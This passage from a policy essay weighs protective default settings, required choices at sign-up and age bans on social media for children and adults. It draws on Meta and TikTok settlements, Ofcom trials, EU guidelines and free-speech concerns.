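A default content filter limits what people see, even if they can turn it off, while turning off autoplay by default doesn't stop anyone from reading or posting anything. EFF fears that Meta's rules for teenagers will hide information about abortion medication, breast cancer and sexual health, as Meta's moderation has in the past. A teenager may be unwilling to ask a parent to unlock this kind of material.

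Privacy defaults can restrict speech too. If TikTok stopped recommending a 17-year-old's videos, as the Commission wants, his videos about a local campaign might never reach the public. This would protect him from strangers, but it would also remove the main way for someone unknown to find an audience on TikTok.

In the United States, a law that imposes some of these defaults may be unconstitutional. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, notes that a federal appeals court preliminarily blocked a California rule similar to the settlement's default of hiding like counts from teenagers, reasoning that the state had less restrictive ways to protect teenagers' mental health. Kosseff argues that states shouldn't use a settlement to get around such rulings. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, adds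 that the people affected, including children, have no real opportunity to challenge these deals.

Defaults for children also affect adults, because a platform has to work out who is a child. Under the settlement, Meta must treat new users as teenagers if they have not had an age check within 14 days, even if they say they are adults. An adult who wants to stay anonymous could therefore end up with a two-hour limit. The settlement caps how often age checks may mistake minors for adults. For commercial methods, the cap is 3% of those aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. EFF found no cap on how often the checks may mistake adults for minors, though adults can appeal.

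### Defaults as an excuse for poor controls

A company can cite its defaults in response to complaints about its feed or its tools. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, observes that the Meta settlement limits how long teenagers spend on the apps but leaves the algorithmic feed, which shapes what they see, largely unchanged. Meetali Jain, who runs a litigation group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relied too much on parental controls and did too little about the feed's design.

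Defaults also can't replace good controls for people with unusual needs. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may need a stricter filter than the average user, and a teenager with a private account still needs to be able to report a classmate. If a regulator only checks which settings are on at sign-up, a platform has less reason to fix a confusing menu.

The EU guidelines partly answer this objection to relying on defaults alone, because they also require tools that children can easily find and use, and feedback buttons that have a lasting effect on recommendations. Companies may still find it cheaper to change a default setting than to fix a reporting system, so regulators will need to test both.

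### A required choice at sign-up

A required choice is a middle option between a default and a hidden setting. The platform preselects nothing, and the user must pick an option before continuing. Everyone who signs up sees the choice, and the platform doesn't have to assume what they want. Ofcom's draft code for adults comes close to this approach by having platforms offer a choice as soon as the user encounters the feature.

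In Ofcom's trials, more adults used the filter when they had to choose a setting than when all content was preselected, but fewer did than when the filter was preselected. Some people may have wanted all content, so the lower uptake isn't necessarily a failure. But children in a similar trial decided within seconds, before they had seen the feed, and a choice made that quickly may show little more about their wishes than a default does.

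Users also tire of required choices when there are many of them. If a platform asked new users to decide separately on each protection in the EU guidelines, they would face more than a dozen questions before seeing a post, and many would press whatever button came first. Required choices suit one or two settings on which reasonable people differ, such as whether to see violent news footage. They would also work better if the platform asked again after users had seen some of the feed, as WeConnect did with its later prompts.

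### Barring children altogether

Some governments have decided that neither settings nor defaults are enough. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025, and the UK has announced plans for a similar bar. The EU's proposal, as described in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026), appears less strict. It is not yet law, but it would bar children under 13, limit those aged 13 and 14 to an hour a day and switch off AI chatbots for minors. *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* (LaCasse) reports that the proposal also requires safety by design, so it would combine age limits with changes to the platforms.

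Some children on VidScroll rejected the safer option because they didn't want to miss what their friends were seeing. A bar on accounts has an advantage over any default here, because children have less to miss if nobody in their class has an account. A bar also doesn't depend on a company designing its filters well.

But an age bar protects only the children it keeps out. A 14-year-old who passes the age check as an adult gets an adult's account, without the private profile or message restrictions that a teenager's account would have given her. A badly enforced bar could therefore leave some children less protected than good defaults would. Meta's minimum age of 13 shows that enforcement can fail, since roughly one in ten younger children in the EU use Instagram or Facebook anyway.

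Banned children also lose contact with friends and supportive communities, and at 16 they may join a platform whose design hasn't changed. Dittmer regards teenage bans as a quick fix that regulates children instead of companies. She is too dismissive of parents who want protection now, but she is right that a ban does nothing for a vulnerable 19-year-old.

### Children and adults

The case for protective defaults is stronger for children than for adults because children face greater possible harm and are not entitled to decide for themselves in the way adults are. An adult stranger's message can be far more dangerous to a 13-year-old than an unwanted restriction would be. Teenagers on Instagram saw 1.5 times more bullying, suicide, hate, nudity and violent content than adults did, according to internal Meta data described by The Jerusalem Post. The case does not depend on how often children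 change their settings, since Ofcom's trial did not find them less likely than adults to do so.

Younger teenagers should have strict defaults on contact, location and visibility, and should not be able to turn some of them off. A 17-year-old has a stronger case for being allowed to change most of them. The EU guidelines similarly recommend giving children more control as they grow older.

For adults, the protections best suited to being on by default are those that leave all content available and are easy to undo, such as turning off autoplay. Requiring users to choose is better for filters on lawful content, because adults disagree about what they want to see. Messages from strangers are a harder case. Blocking them by default would protect many women from harassment, but a councillor might not realise that it was also blocking messages from her residents.
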